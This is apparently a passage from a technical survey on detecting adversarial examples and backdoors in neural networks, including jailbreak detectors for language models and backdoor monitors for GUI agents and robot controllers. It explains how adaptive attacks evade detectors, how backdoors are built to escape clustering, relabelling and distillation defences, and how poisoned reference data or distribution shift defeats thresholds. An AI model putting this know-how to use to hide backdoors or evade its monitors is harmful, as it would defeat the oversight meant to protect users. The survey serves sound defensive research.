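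The Mahalanobis distance would do better in this case. With a covariance matrix estimated from clean dog images, the centre of the poisoned group scores 4²/1 = 16, well above the threshold of about 9.2 that flags 1% of clean dog images. But an attacker who knows how the score is computed can aim for a low one. An adversarial example whose activations land exactly on the class mean scores 0, so it looks more typical than almost any real dog image. If attacked and normal inputs produce the same distribution of activations, no detector that reads only those activations can do better than chance.

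### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested whether attackers could evade ten detectors from seven recent papers. They began with an attacker who doesn't know a detector is present but uses a strong attack, which searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen label. Against this attacker, six of the ten detectors were much weaker than believed.

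One of these detectors was a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, while flagging 28% of harmless images. Another detector, kernel density estimation, measures how close the activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training examples with the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original images.

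They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, so the attacker could search for a small change that produced the wrong label and kept the detector's score low. This worked against all ten detectors. To get past the second network, the average change had to be 34% larger, but it was still too small to see.

Some traces were real but had little to do with the attack. One detector used the fact that adversarial examples of handwritten digits scored unusually high on the last principal components, the directions in which normal images vary least. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the dataset but become slightly positive under a typical attack. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, the difference between adversarial and normal images disappeared.

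The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack, and would have looked fairly secure if they had stopped there. They then changed the quantity that the attack minimises, and 98% of attempts succeeded.

### When developers attack their own defences

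By 2020, nearly all new defences were published with some test against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors, and circumvented them all. Most of the developers had also tried adaptive attacks, but often reused one that had worked against an earlier defence.

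One of the detectors adds random noise to a query and checks how much the model's class scores shift. Its developers assumed that noise shifts the scores of adversarial examples more than those of normal images. Tramèr and colleagues found that the standard attacks stood out because they produce images that are either classified with abnormally high confidence, as with PGD, or barely past the decision boundary. An adaptive attacker can avoid both extremes by imitating the class scores of a genuine image from another class. This reduced the detection rate from the published 71% to 17%, and a version that also accounted for the noise reduced it to zero, which is lower than the false positive rate.

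Breaking a defence takes a lot of work, so Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, looked for a quicker way to recognise a weak evaluation. They plant adversarial examples in the model and check whether the developers' attack finds them:

1. Take a clean image, and sample some points close to it and others at the edge of the range that the attacker may use.
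2. Keep the network's layers but replace the last one with a new two-class layer, trained to separate the close points from the edge points. Every edge point is now an adversarial example by construction.
3. Run the original attack on this modified model, and repeat the procedure for many images. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them.
4. Run a random search as well. If that succeeds nearly as often, the test is too easy to mean anything.

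An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones the detector doesn't flag. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an example the detector does flag, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed. Passing is necessary for a sound evaluation but doesn't guarantee one, since the two that passed were also flawed. The developers' attack on one previously unbroken detector scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one, because it targeted only the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that scored 99%, and the defended model's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 99% to below 12%.

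Some designers now train the detector against attackers who know about it. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copy the classifier and train the copy, called a verifier, on images that fool the classifier and challenge the verifier too. The detector flags a query when the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. With a false positive rate of about 5% and the same limit on each pixel's change as in training, an informed attacker still got past the detector in 51% to 58% of cases on three image datasets. When one attack was limited by the Euclidean length of the change instead, it got past in about 95% of cases on two of the datasets and 38% on the third.

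Even so, the verifier clearly beat four simpler detectors under direct attack, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that detection can be as hard as classifying the attacked images correctly when the attacker is fully informed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Attackers have also defeated detectors that read the activations of language models. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two studies in which adaptive attacks broke published language-model defences of various kinds, eight in one study and twelve in the other.

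### Backdoors that don't form a cluster

For backdoors, the strong claim is usually latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate clusters in the latent space of a backdoored model. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that this holds for six existing attacks. They then asked whether an attacker who controls only a small part of the training data could prevent this separation.

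They suspected that the clusters form because the model learns to rely on the trigger and ignore the rest of the image. To discourage this, they gave many of the triggered training images their correct labels, much as Tang and colleagues did with their cover images. They also used weak, varied triggers in training and kept the full-strength trigger for the attack. Adaptive-Blend applies these changes to the Blend attack, and Adaptive-Patch applies them to small patches like those of BadNets.

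Each attack used 150 mislabelled images on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues tested four detectors, including SCAn, which Tang and colleagues developed, and SPECTRE, which refines spectral signatures with more robust statistics. These are the shares of the mislabelled images that each detector removed:

| Detector | BadNets | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
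| Activation Clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE, which uses better statistics, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images for all six older attacks. But after Qi and colleagues cleaned the data with SPECTRE and retrained the model, Adaptive-Patch still had an attack success rate of 94.8% and Adaptive-Blend 69.0%.

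The weaker claim, that poisoned and clean examples differ at least somewhat, still held when Qi and colleagues fitted a linear boundary using the true labels, though the difference was much smaller than before. They add that attackers who control the whole training process have made the two groups indistinguishable in the latent space.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, still treat latent separability as the fundamental difference between backdoored and clean models, and blame the earlier failures on measuring it by clusters and distances. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) accepts that strong attacks easily break the separation, and uses the influence of training examples instead. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) also assumes that backdoor features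 are separable from ordinary ones, but its tests include Adaptive-Blend and a new attack aimed at the method. Adaptive tests like these are becoming more common, and Fu and colleagues also ran them on UniGuard.

### What hiding costs the attacker

A defender can accept all of this and still want a detector, reasoning that hiding makes an attack harder and that real attackers know less than researchers do.

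There is some evidence that hiding an attack makes it less effective or requires larger changes to the input. Adaptive-Blend had an attack success rate of 76.5% without any defence, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend. When Qi and colleagues tripled the number of correctly labelled triggered images, the rate fell to 56.5%. The attack also became easier to detect when they used 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150, so the attacker has to keep that number small. One of Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors, which randomly switches off parts of the network, forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack got past its detector only by adding a lot of noise, though that detector looks for series of similar queries, not unusual activations.

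But making an attack harder protects the defender only if the attacker can't overcome the added difficulty. The changes that were five times larger were still invisible. Adaptive-Patch had a success rate of 97.5%, only 2.4 percentage points below BadNets, and was much harder to detect. Five of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested didn't make attacks any harder.

Restricting an attacker's knowledge or access seems to help less than defenders might hope. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew the classifier and the type of detector, but not the detector's weights. The attacker trained a similar detector on different data and designed adversarial examples to evade it. Against the detector that reads inner layers, 84% of these examples also evaded the defender's version, and 98% did when the attacker made the changes 28% larger. Qi and colleagues' backdoor attacker never touched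 the training process and needed only 300 to 450 altered images.

Better evidence for the defender's case would come from tests that fix the size of the change, or the number of poisoned images, and give the attacker increasing computing time and queries. If the attack success rate levelled off well below that of an attacker who faces no detector, this would show that avoiding detection makes the attack less successful. The attack would also have to pass both versions of Zimmermann and colleagues' test, since otherwise the levelling off might only mean that the attack was weak. Researchers played the attacker in all of these experiments, so finding out whether real attackers lack the necessary knowledge would take records of attacks on systems in use.

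## The premise that the defender has clean reference data

Defenders use reference data to learn what is normal and to set the threshold. Trigger searches such as Neural Cleanse also test candidate triggers on it. A defender who decides that a model has a backdoor may also use reference data to repair the model, for example by training it a little further on clean examples so that it stops responding to the trigger.

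The amount of clean data needed varies widely. TED++ can work with two examples per class, while *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes 1,000 in total. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a trigger search for classifiers built on the image-and-text model CLIP, needs 1,000 images but no labels. The success rate of the triggers it reconstructs falls by 5–10% with 500 images and by 50–60% with 100. Tests of repair methods often allow 5% of the original training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

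A company that trains its own model can set some data aside and inspect it. Someone who downloads a finished model often can't, because many models on sharing platforms come without any validation data, as *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out. If the supplier does provide examples, they come from the party the defender is trying to check. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who delivers a backdoored model with a few validation samples, which the defender assumes are clean. If the supplier provides no examples, the defender has to collect similar data elsewhere or generate it.

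### A threshold with a guarantee

If the defender does have clean data, it can provide a guarantee on false alarms. The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses ranks and so doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed. For a target false positive rate α, the defender does the following:

1. Compute the scores of n reference examples and sort them from lowest to highest.
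2. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Use the k-th score as the threshold τ, and flag any query that scores higher.

With 99 reference scores and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score, or the fifth highest. If a harmless query comes from the same source as the reference examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (leaving ties aside). The detector flags the query only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is exactly 5%, however crude the score is.

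The number of reference examples limits how low the false-positive rate can go. With 99 examples, the strictest threshold is the highest reference score, which gives a rate of 1%. With two examples for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, TED++ could not guarantee a rate below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. A service with very rare attacks might need a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take at least 9,999 examples.

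The 5% is also an average over all the reference sets the defender might have drawn. A given set of 99 may happen to contain few high scores, and then the threshold is too low for as long as the defender uses that set. About one set in 40 would give an actual false positive rate above 10%.

Xian and colleagues therefore offer a stronger guarantee, which covers the reference set that the defender actually has. They choose τ so that the share of reference scores at or below it is

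1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The false positive rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The square root is a large safety margin. With 1,000 examples, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so only about 7 of the 1,000 reference examples may score above the threshold. With 99 examples, the margin exceeds the 5% target, so the formula has no solution and the method uses the highest reference score as the threshold instead. A target of 1% would require more than 18,000 examples, partly because the formula is conservative. An exact calculation shows that 299 examples are enough for the same guarantee if the defender uses the highest reference score as the threshold.

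Both guarantees require the reference examples and future harmless inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Xian and colleagues assume the somewhat stronger condition that all are independent draws from the same distribution. Even without an attacker, a defender can violate exchangeability by using clean but unrepresentative reference data, or by fitting the score and setting the threshold on the same examples. The examples used to fit a score tend to look more typical under it than new ones do. The usual remedy is to split the reference data, which halves the amount available for each purpose. Xian and colleagues describe using a single validation set for both, but the false positive rates in their tests were still consistent with the guarantee.

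Few detectors come with a guaranteed bound on false positives. *IDEA* (2026), which detects backdoors in agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares its method with six earlier ones, including STRIP and the Mahalanobis distance. None of the six was published with such a bound. Adding one is easy, and the *IDEA* experiments do so by using conformal thresholds for every detector. *RPP* (2026) uses nearly the same rule to search for poisoned training examples.

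None of this guarantees that the detector catches attacks. A detector that gives every input a random score also has a false positive rate of 5%, and it catches 5% of attacks. Xian and colleagues note that nobody can prove a detection rate without assuming something about the attack. They derive the best possible score for a simple case, in which clean data follows a normal distribution, the classifier is linear and the trigger adds a fixed shift of known length. For real networks they substitute a Mahalanobis distance, computed on the activations just before the output. Because 1,000 examples are few for estimating a covariance matrix in hundreds of dimensions, they stabilise the estimate by blending it with a multiple of the identity matrix. On CIFAR-10 their detector had an AUROC between 0.92 and 1 for ten attacks, including Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, while STRIP's ranged from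 0.39 to 1. On traffic signs their detector's AUROC fell to 0.71 for the source-specific backdoor of Tang and colleagues, although the guarantee on false positives was the same as for every other attack.

### When the reference data is contaminated

Suppose that some of the 99 reference examples carry the attacker's trigger and the defender doesn't know it. To isolate the effect, suppose also that the detector is otherwise perfect, so every triggered input scores higher than every harmless one. The fifth-highest reference score may now belong to a triggered example, and a new attack has to beat it. If c of the reference examples are triggered and the threshold is the r-th highest score, the detection rate is r/(c + 1) once c is at least r:

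| Triggered examples among the 99 | Detection rate, 5% target | Detection rate, 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 45% | 9% |
| 20 | 24% | 5% |

A stricter false-alarm target makes the detector more fragile. At 1%, a single bad example halves the detection rate. These figures assume that the bad examples are typical of later attacks. An attacker who could choose the bad examples would pick ones with extreme scores. One such example at the 1% target, or five at the 5% target, would let every ordinary attack through. The defender would see no sign of trouble, because a threshold that is too high produces fewer false alarms.

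Contamination also distorts the detector's estimate of normal activations. In the earlier example with two activations, the poisoned examples were first centred on (8, 0). A Mahalanobis detector fitted to clean data alone would give that point a score of 64, far above the 1% threshold of about 9.2. If the defender instead fits the detector to the mix of 90 clean and 10 poisoned examples, the mean of the first activation moves to 0.8 and its variance grows to 6.76. The same point then scores only 7.2²/6.76, or about 7.7, and passes.

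Purity matters just as much when the reference set is meant to contain attacks. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses training examples that are probably poisoned as its reference set, so that its conformal guarantee limits the share of poisoned examples it misses. That guarantee requires the reference examples to be exchangeable with the poisoned ones still to be found, so the paper measures how many of the reference examples are truly poisoned.

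### Clean images with changed labels

A defender who wants to be sure of the data might look through the images for stickers, faint overlays or distortions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, built a backdoor for which such an inspection would find nothing, because they changed only labels. Instead of inventing a trigger and adding it to images, they looked for a pattern that many images already share:

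1. Choose a part of the image to examine, such as the 4 × 4 patch in the bottom right corner, or the low frequencies that describe its broad variations in brightness and colour.
2. Among 10,000 images, find the example of that part whose nearest neighbours are closest, counting enough neighbours to make up the desired share of the data (5% for the patch and 3% for the frequencies).
3. Give every training image that is close enough to this example the attacker's target label, and train the model.
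4. To attack, paste the patch into a new image, or replace its low frequencies with those of the example.

On ImageNet, both versions worked on more than 99.9% of attacked images. Lee, Kim and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor survives distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the original's outputs on clean images. Distillation usually removes backdoors because the trigger is absent from those images, so the student doesn't learn the original's response to it. The success rates of BadNets, Blend and WaNet fell from at least 98% to below 1%. The backdoors made by relabelling kept success rates of 94.8% to 99.0%, because ordinary clean images contain the pattern and the student learned the rule from them.

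Reference data can therefore be unsafe even if nobody has tampered with it. At a rate of 3%, about three in every 99 untouched reference images should match the attacker's pattern. If the model has learned the rule well, these images will set off the backdoor, and the detector will count the resulting activations as normal. In the table above, three such examples would reduce the detection rate at a 1% target to 25%. A defender with correct labels could remove most of them by discarding the reference images that the model misclassifies. The model would also assign the same label to all the misclassified images, which might raise suspicion.

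Lee, Kim and colleagues tested two detectors. Spectral signatures left the attack success rate at 93% or higher, and STRIP left it between 38% and 96%. The repair methods had mixed results. One of them, CLP, eliminated the patch version of the attack but left the frequency version with a success rate of 97% or more. Distillation removed both versions when the clean images came from 50 classes that did not include the target.

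Someone who has the original labels can spot the attack much more easily. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so relabelling 3% of the images adds more than 38,000 to a class that normally has about 1,300. Counting the labels would expose this at once. But Lee, Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training and releases only the model.

### Repairing a model with data from elsewhere

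A defender without the original training data might try to repair the model with similar data from another source. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested how much the source matters. They planted seven kinds of backdoor, poisoning 10% of the training data, and applied seven repair methods, each with an extra dataset 5% the size of the original training set. These are results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with two of the methods, ordinary fine-tuning and a variant called FT-SAM:

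| Source of the extra images | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Attack success, fine-tuning | Accuracy, FT-SAM | Attack success, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original data | 88.7% | 1.9% | 90.2% | 1.2% |
| Original data with altered brightness | 88.2% | 1.6% | 89.7% | 1.6% |
| Made by a generative model | 86.2% | 3.2% | 87.8% | 0.8% |
| Taken from ImageNet and shrunk | 76.4% | 1.7% | 79.7% | 0.8% |

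Images from all four sources removed the backdoor, but accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower with the outside images than with images held back from the original data. Methods that change only a small part of the network lost somewhat less accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also tried clean images from the model's training set, selected with perfect knowledge of which ones were poisoned. These preserved accuracy best but were sometimes worse at removing the backdoor, notably with fine-tuning against Blend. This is probably because the model already fits these images, so training on them leaves its weights close to the backdoored ones. The most representative data is therefore not always the best for repair, although it is the best for setting a threshold.

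Wei and colleagues adjust each outside image before the repair to make it more useful. They look for a change of at most 0.1 per pixel value that makes the suspect model more confident of the image's correct label. The adjusted images then resemble the training data more closely, at least in the model's latent representations. With this step, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet images rose from 76.4% to 85.1%, and the attack success rate fell slightly to 1.1%. In other cases the attack success rate rose a little.

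Using a backdoored model to guide its own repair is somewhat risky, because the quickest way to make it confident of the target label may be to add something like the trigger. The method limits the change to each image to prevent this, and Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images did not look poisoned. It still needs outside data reasonably similar to the original data.

### Detection with little data or none

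DeBackdoor needs far less data than most methods. Popovic and colleagues found that 32 clean images were enough, and the defender has to run the model but doesn't need to see its weights. So few images are enough because the method uses them to search for a trigger that sends nearly all of them to one label, rather than to learn what is normal.

The success rate itself is a poor guide for such a search, since it changes only when an image's label flips. DeBackdoor replaces it with a smooth version,

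(1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

where b is the number of images, δ(x) is the probability the model gives the target label minus the highest probability it gives any other label, and λ controls how sharply the score reacts. The search starts from a random trigger and makes random changes to it. It keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it, but fewer of these as time goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck early on a mediocre trigger. It repeats this for each label, and for each kind of trigger on a list that includes patches, blends and warps.

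In a public competition with 2,000 models, DeBackdoor had a perfect AUROC except for patches on handwritten digits, where it scored 0.9. Some of those patches were 10 × 10 pixels on a 28 × 28 image, large enough to redraw the digit, so the search found "triggers" in clean models too.

The threshold can be hard to set even when the AUROC is perfect. Popovic and colleagues use 95% as their standard threshold, and models with a WaNet backdoor all averaged above that. For LIRA, an attack that trains a second network to produce faint noise, the AUROC was also perfect, but backdoored CIFAR-10 models scored only 75% on average, against 16% for clean ones. A threshold between the two would work, but the defender would need to have scored other models to know where to put it. The reference data for a model detector's threshold is therefore a set of whole models. *CLIP-Inspector* recommends a small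 set of clean and poisoned ones, which someone with a single downloaded model is unlikely to have.

The other weaknesses concern the attacker's choices. An attacker who supplies the 32 images can mislead the defender even if all of them are clean, for instance by leaving out the one class on which a source-specific trigger works. Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software because it can miss an attack unlike any on its list. Riaz and Yu (2026) found in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that DeBackdoor and three other detectors work less well when the attacker trains the backdoor to succeed only rarely.

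Data-free detectors use no clean examples at all. FreeEagle generates artificial activations that make the model choose each label, then checks whether any label behaves abnormally. Popovic and colleagues list results, mostly taken from the original FreeEagle study, for six kinds of backdoor on four datasets. FreeEagle detected between 70% and 100% of backdoored models with a false positive rate of at most 5%. It often did better than Neural Cleanse, which used clean images. Another data-free method, DF-TND, detected at most 3% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models.

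Those tests used models trained for the purpose. People who need a data-free detector are more likely to have a pre-trained model, which someone else trained, usually on a large general dataset, for others to adapt. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of this case, covering more than 30,000 models and the common backdoor attacks. Existing data-free methods failed on most of the pre-trained models, and Zhao and colleagues warn that these methods create a false sense of security.

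Improving the existing methods helped but left serious vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues then used convergence speed (how quickly an optimisation settles on an answer) as an extra signal. It is a by-product of the computation, so a detector can record it without clean data. They used it to diagnose the remaining failures and to build a new detector that outperformed the earlier ones. They still consider the problem open and list ways of evading detection that their work doesn't resolve.

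## The premise that normal inputs stay the same after deployment

Reference data can be clean and still go out of date. If a company redesigns its website, the screens a software agent sees there are as harmless as before, but they no longer look like the normal examples the detector was trained on.

This matters most for a one-class detector, which learns from harmless examples alone. Its score therefore measures only how unfamiliar an input is. Attacks tend to score high, but new kinds of harmless input can too.

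*Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) used this. Its detector, designed for adversarial examples, also reacted to photographs with ordinary corruptions. Corrupted images that the classifier now got wrong had average scores 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as those of corrupted images whose predicted class stayed the same. The paper therefore also proposes using the score to measure harmful changes in the data. But a user can't tell from a high score whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary problem such as a dirty lens.

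A second test can help to separate unusual clean inputs from attacks. *IDEA*, the detector for agents that operate graphical interfaces, first measures how far the agent's internal state is from its normal states. About 5% of clean steps and 98–100% of triggered ones are unusual enough to go on to the second test, which checks whether the agent still responds to its instructions and whether one region of the screen dominates its decision. This test flags about one in seven of the unusual clean steps, so the overall false positive rate is below 1%. If half of all clean steps became unusual in the same way, the rate would rise to about 7%. The conformal guarantee wouldn't prevent this, because it holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the reference data.

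### What a shift does to the threshold

Under the old distribution of harmless inputs, the threshold τ gives the intended false positive rate α:

P_old(s(x) > τ) = α

What the user experiences is the realised false positive rate, which uses the same threshold but the new distribution of harmless inputs:

realised false positive rate = P_new(s(x) > τ)

The two rates can differ widely even if most inputs look the same as before, because only the share of scores above τ matters.

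Suppose that normal inputs have scores distributed as N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that attacks have scores distributed as N(4, 1). A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 95%. These are the effects of two possible shifts:

| Situation | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
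| Normal scores rise by 1, same threshold | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Normal scores rise by 1, threshold raised to 3.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 1, same threshold | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |

If only the normal scores rise, the AUROC barely changes, but the defender has to accept either nine times as many false alarms or a lower detection rate. In the service with a million inputs and 100 attacks a day, the old threshold would now produce about 92,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real. Raising the threshold restores the old false positive rate, but the detector then misses a quarter of the attacks because the scores of normal inputs and attacks are now closer together.

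The problem in the last row is easier to repair because the distance between the two groups is unchanged, so lowering the threshold to 1.33 would restore both original rates. But it is harder to notice, because the only symptom is that false alarms almost stop, and few users would complain about that.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured such a shift for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. They set each detector's threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users. MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of harmless and malicious examples, had a false positive rate between 11.6% and 27.2% on one set of user prompts, depending on the language model. On another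 set, the false positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

With only 200 prompts, a rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but most results were higher. Calibrating MTK on an equally small sample of real users' prompts gave fewer false positives, so the main problem was where the prompts came from.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% but reduced detection, as in the third row of the table. On the language model Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold used for the 96.5% figure had flagged 23.6% of harmless user prompts.

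Inputs can change visibly without affecting the score. The *IDEA* experiments applied six harmless changes to screenshots, including noise, inverted colours and an added banner, and the alarm rate stayed between 0.5% and 0.9%. Leaving out the usual resizing, one of the six, cut the agent's accuracy from 86% to about 53% without raising the alarm rate. But none of the six moved the agent's internal state the way a trigger does, and they don't show how the detector would react to new apps or layouts. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.99 for its detector under harmless Gaussian noise. This is encouraging, but noise is a narrow test, and an AUROC doesn't show whether the old threshold still gives the intended false positive rate.

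### The same detectors on familiar and new tasks

A more demanding test is to change the system's task. *TMT* (2026) studies backdoored models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, the robot had ten household tasks, such as putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. The detectors learned from rollouts (complete attempts at a task) without a trigger on three of the tasks and were tested on the other seven. In a separate setting, they learned from trigger-free rollouts on all tasks. A rollout counts as flagged if the detector raises an alarm at any point.

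The tests used three backdoors:

- BadVLA uses a white patch to make the robot fail its task.
- GoBA uses a physical object, a "toxic box", which the robot picks up instead of the objects in its instructions.
- DropVLA uses the word "carefully" and a red dot together to make the robot open its gripper.

The table compares detectors fitted on all tasks (first figure) with detectors tested on new tasks (second figure). RND, LogpZO, ReDiffuser and FIPER were designed to detect anomalies or likely failures, and *TMT* adapts them to detect backdoors.

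| Backdoor and detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, RND | 99.2% → 1.4% | 3.4% → 8.6% | 0.995 → 0.448 |
| BadVLA, ReDiffuser | 100% → 100% | 3.6% → 4.0% | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| BadVLA, TMT | 100% → 100% | 1.6% → 0.6% | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| GoBA, STRIP | 80.4% → 4.0% | 3.0% → 0% | 0.949 → 0.940 |
| GoBA, LogpZO | 99.6% → 0.3% | 11.6% → 41.4% | 0.985 → 0.138 |
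| GoBA, ReDiffuser | 69.0% → 15.1% | 4.4% → 0.3% | 0.979 → 0.626 |
| GoBA, TMT | 95.4% → 83.4% | 0.6% → 8.6% | 0.996 → 0.983 |
| DropVLA, FIPER | 100% → 26.0% | 6.9% → 0% | 0.996 → 0.955 |
| DropVLA, TMT | 100% → 73.6% | 1.3% → 0% | 1.000 → 1.000 |

STRIP, which looks for predictions that stay unusually stable when the input is altered, failed on GoBA because of its threshold. Its AUROC hardly changed, so it still ranked most attacked rollouts above most harmless ones. But the threshold learned on three tasks was too high for the other seven, and almost no rollouts reached it, whether attacked or harmless. A new threshold might recover much of the lost detection, though an AUROC of 0.94 doesn't guarantee that. FIPER had the same problem on DropVLA.

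LogpZO's failure on GoBA was worse because its scores usually ranked rollouts in the wrong order. Its AUROC of 0.138 means that a harmless rollout scored higher than an attacked one in about 86% of pairs, which no choice of threshold can fix. Reversing the score would help on GoBA, but the defender would have to know that in advance, and it would not help on BadVLA, where the AUROC was 0.503.

Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the centre of the normal data, flagged 42.86% of attacked GoBA rollouts and the same share of harmless ones. That share is three sevenths, which suggests that it flagged every rollout on three of the seven new tasks and none on the other four. If so, its flags depended on the task and not on whether the trigger was present.

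Detection also depends on the type of attack. ReDiffuser caught every BadVLA rollout on new tasks but only 15.1% of GoBA rollouts. BadVLA disrupts the robot's behaviour, whereas a robot under GoBA approaches, grasps and carries an object much as it would in a normal task. *TMT* suggests that detectors of anomalous behaviour may struggle because this behaviour is coherent.

Tehabsim and colleagues found both kinds of failure among jailbreak detectors. On Llama-2, MTK ranked one type of jailbreak well, with an AUROC of 0.942, but caught only 11.4% of these jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. A threshold with a false positive rate of 7.6% would have caught all of them, because their scores were bunched just below the one used. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.09 for the same type of jailbreak on Llama-3, so a different threshold would not have helped.

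### How TMT handles new tasks

TMT's own detector has two branches, and either can raise an alarm. The first examines the model's input after the model has converted it into a sequence of vectors called tokens. Let X be the N tokens, each with d numbers, and let c be the average of the tokens from the previous step. In training, the method mixes X with random noise ε,

Z = (1 − t)X + tε

and a network f learns to predict ε − X from Z, t and c. In use, t is 0, so the network receives X without noise. Since ε averages to zero, the best prediction is then −X, and the score is the remaining error:

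s = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (Nd)

The error should be small for tokens like those in the training data and large for others.

The second branch examines how the tokens change between layers. If H_ℓ holds the tokens at layer ℓ, and σ_ℓ is the typical size of the change there, a second network learns to predict

Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

from H_ℓ. The score is the average error for the K tokens with the worst predictions at one chosen layer. A new task changes the tokens themselves, but the rule by which one layer's tokens follow from the previous layer's may change less.

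The results for the separate branches support this idea. On GoBA, the first branch's detection rate fell from 95.4% on familiar tasks to 0.6% on new ones, while the second branch's fell only from 88.8% to 83.4%. On DropVLA, the first branch's rate fell from 100% to 15.2%, while the second's rose from 72.0% to 73.6%. Nearly all of TMT's success on new tasks for these two backdoors therefore comes from the second branch. The shift still affects that branch, raising its false positive rate on GoBA from 0.2% to 7.4%. With both branches active, the rate was 8.6%, or about one harmless attempt in twelve.

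On DropVLA, the problem was again the threshold. TMT's AUROC rounds to 1.000 on the new tasks, so a lower threshold would have caught nearly all the attacks with few false alarms. When TMT caught a DropVLA attack, the first alarm came on average 5.7 steps after the trigger appeared, which may be too late to prevent an injury if the robot is holding a knife.

TMT's tests on new tasks also measure detection only after the system has already caught the backdoor once on a familiar task. TMT uses that earlier detection to choose which layer its second branch monitors. When the first branch flags a suspicious rollout on a familiar task, TMT confirms that the changes between layers are also abnormal and picks the layer with the largest deviation. No person has to label the rollout as malicious, but an attacker who first used the trigger on a new task would face a weaker detector.

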